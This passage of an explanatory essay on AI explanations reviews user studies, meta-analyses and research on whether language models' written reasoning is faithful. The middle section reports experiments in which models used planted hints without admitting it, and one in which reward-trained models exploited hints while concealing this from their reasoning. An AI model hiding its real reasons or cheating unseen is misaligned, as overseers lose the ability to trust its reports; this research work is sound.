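| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points, and only the students who read them did better than the AI's own 60 percent. These students still failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong answers they saw. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrections, which looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how reliable the differences in the last column are. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the AI's answers alone helped.

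Explanations helped much less with visual puzzles, where students had to find the missing picture in a grid. Students got 24.6 percent right without AI and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent right with an AI's answer. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no clear difference. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2 percent of its errors, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

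A smaller experiment gave 27 students the AI's help in stages. Their accuracy on the puzzles rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 percent) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

The law questions may have suited explanations because both are text. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the question, but to check a verbal description of a visual pattern, they have to translate it back into an image. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason, but the experiments also used different AI models, so the explanations of the law questions may simply have been better.

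For the visual puzzles, the best result came from a rule that ignored explanations. It accepted the AI's answer when the model gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have got 69.5 percent right, but the researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so it still needs to be tested with new people.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether people use the information an explanation gives about a specific case. People judged how large a model's error was on each case. Some read a text that a language model had written about that case, and others read a text written about a different one. Accuracy was 47.9 percent with the right text, 45.8 percent with the wrong text and 45.0 percent with no text, and the differences were well within chance. The right text made people more confident, and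 the wrong text seemed to do so almost as much (p = 0.051).

### What happens across many studies?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the most recent meta-analysis of how people perform with AI. AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI and update the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

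Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations (p = 0.002), a result they treat as exploratory. It doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain. The gain is measured against people who had no AI, so it includes the effect of the AI's advice, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) rightly compares people who received AI advice with an explanation to people who received only the advice. Across 27 articles on classification tasks, explanations improved performance only slightly. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits.

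One reason for the small gain may be that people in these experiments rarely find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 earlier studies. Participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only ten of them. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range for this estimate includes zero.

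None of those studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so feedback may not be what made the difference. It is a plausible cause, though, because people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong advice. A loan officer who later sees who repaid could learn this about the lender's software, but an applicant who receives one letter can't.

### Do a model's stated reasons predict what it does?

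None of these results depends on whether the explanations were faithful. The empty explanations in the nutrition app weren't false, and a language model's explanation of its answer to a law question can be a good argument even if the model didn't reach the answer that way.

One way to test a stated reason is to work out what it implies for other cases and see whether the system behaves that way. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The researchers measure

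> precision = cases where the model does what its explanation implies / cases where the explanation implies an answer

and found that precision had little to do with how plausible people found an explanation.

The lender's false letter has low precision. It gives a minimum income of 35,000, which implies that the lender refuses everyone who earns less. If applicants are spread evenly over the lender's ranges of income, debt ratio and time in the job, the lender would refuse only 42 percent of those earning less than 35,000 under its formula, so the letter's precision for them is 42 percent.

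The test also exposes the error in the clerk's letter, which cited the applicant's score when the real reason for the refusal was a past bankruptcy. The letter implies that ten more points would have been enough. But if the lender reruns her application with a debt ratio of 40 percent, her score rises to 40 points and the system still refuses her.

For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, researchers often plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it:

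1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They read the model's reasoning to see whether it admits using the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate honesty.

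The researchers also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for giving that answer. The models learned to use the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six set-ups their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time, so someone who relied on that reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating.

Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a hint 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model that wasn't trained to reason. R1's rate was well below that in Anthropic's tests, at 39 percent, probably because the two teams used different hints and standards for what counts as a mention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models almost always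 revealed their use of a hint when the hint was too complicated to use without writing down the steps.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The two answers can't both be right, so something other than the stated facts must have influenced at least one of them. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 percent of the pairs. The rate was far lower for reasoning models, at 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

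Researchers still found omissions in 2026. For example, the natural language autoencoder helped show that Claude Opus 4.6 had disregarded a tool's result without mentioning the conflict.

These tests only find influences that somebody thinks to vary. Suppose a model refuses a loan applicant and gives "heavy debts" as the reason, when her address also counted against her. Reducing her debts may reverse the decision, as the explanation implies, and the lender will notice the effect of the address only if it tries changing that too. Failing such a test is therefore conclusive, but passing shows only that the model's stated reason held up against the changes somebody tried.

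### How much truth can an explanation give up for clarity?

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that strict truth is too high a standard. They count a reason as a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the recipient to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. They point to twentieth-century models of the atom, many of which physicists later replaced, though each still explained a good deal. Newton's mechanics is likewise still useful, although relativity is more accurate.

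Besold and Uckelman also discuss old explanations of thunder, such as Zeus throwing his thunderbolt. That explanation could be relevant to someone who asks about thunder, and would even suggest an action, such as making a sacrifice. They call it a poor explanation because it is so far from the truth. But they don't say how close to the truth an explanation has to be, which a lender would need to know before simplifying a letter.

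In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a simplified account of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because an account that was always right would be the model itself. If the account agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell. Rudin recommends that banks and courts use models that people can read directly, which she argues are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful, named quantities.

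*How do I fool you?* (2019) supports her worry. In its experiment, misleading explanations led domain experts to trust a model that they found untrustworthy when they saw how it really worked.

An overall rate of agreement can also make a bad simplification look good. With applicants spread evenly over the lender's three ranges, the false rule about a minimum income gives the same decision as the real formula for 76 percent of them. But the lender accepts 82 percent of all applicants, so a rule that accepts everybody would match the formula more often.

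Besold and Uckelman's second condition suggests a better standard than a percentage. An explanation meant to help people act is close enough to the truth when it leads them to the same choice as the full account would. Newton's mechanics meets this standard for an engineer building a bridge. So does Reiter's simplified account of a smoker's cancer risk, because it gives him the same reason to stop smoking as the model's calculation would. The minimum-income explanation does not, because it would discourage the applicant from paying off her debts.

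This standard only works if the explainer knows which choices the recipient faces. The lender may expect her to apply again, but she may complain to a regulator instead. A simplification that was harmless for reapplying could then become a false statement in a legal dispute. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where people may contest a decision.

In such cases the lender should make its explanations less complete before it makes them less sound. The lender can correct an omission that misleads the applicant by adding a sentence, but it has to retract a false statement.

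Rudin's remedy isn't available for language models, because nobody has a readable formula that can do what they do. People who use these models therefore have to choose between an imperfect explanation and none, but they can at least ask for an explanation that somebody has tested.

### How to test an explanation without asking whether people like it

To test focus, the lender could recruit people, show them the refused applicant's details, and ask which of three changes would get her a loan:

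- a debt ratio of 38 percent
- an income of 33,000
- seven years in her job

Only the first works, with 42 points against 36 and 38. One group would read her letter, a second would read none, and a third would read one written for someone else. If the third group did as well as the first, her letter would not answer her question. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by the difference between the first two groups, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. It also estimates how much better people could do if they made the best use of the information. In two earlier experiments, where people judged whether texts were deceptive or positive, they could have improved by roughly 10 and 15 percent over what they achieved with the AI's answer alone.

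A test of vocabulary should make people apply a term. The lender could describe someone who earns 2,500 a month, pays 1,000 a month towards loans and owes 15,000 in total, and ask for the debt ratio. The right answer is 40 percent. Anyone who answers 50 percent has probably divided the total debt by a year's income, so the lender would know to explain "debt ratio".

The lender could choose the level of detail by starting with its shortest letter and adding one piece of information at a time, keeping each addition only if people then do better on a task they care about. Some of the test files should contain mistakes, such as three years in the job instead of five. Extra detail can make people more confident without helping them catch errors, so the lender should count separately how often they accept a correct decision and how often they notice a wrong one. The lender should also record how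 long people take, since two letters may lead to the same answers while one takes twice as long to read.

An explanation's faithfulness has to be tested on the system itself, because recipients can't see what produced the result. The letter about debt implies that the lender would have accepted the applicant at 40 percent and refused her at 41, so the lender should run both cases through the software that made the decision, not a simplified copy. The lender should then change things the letter doesn't mention, such as her address or a past bankruptcy. If one of these changes reverses the decision, the letter has left out something that mattered. The lender can run these checks automatically before sending each letter.
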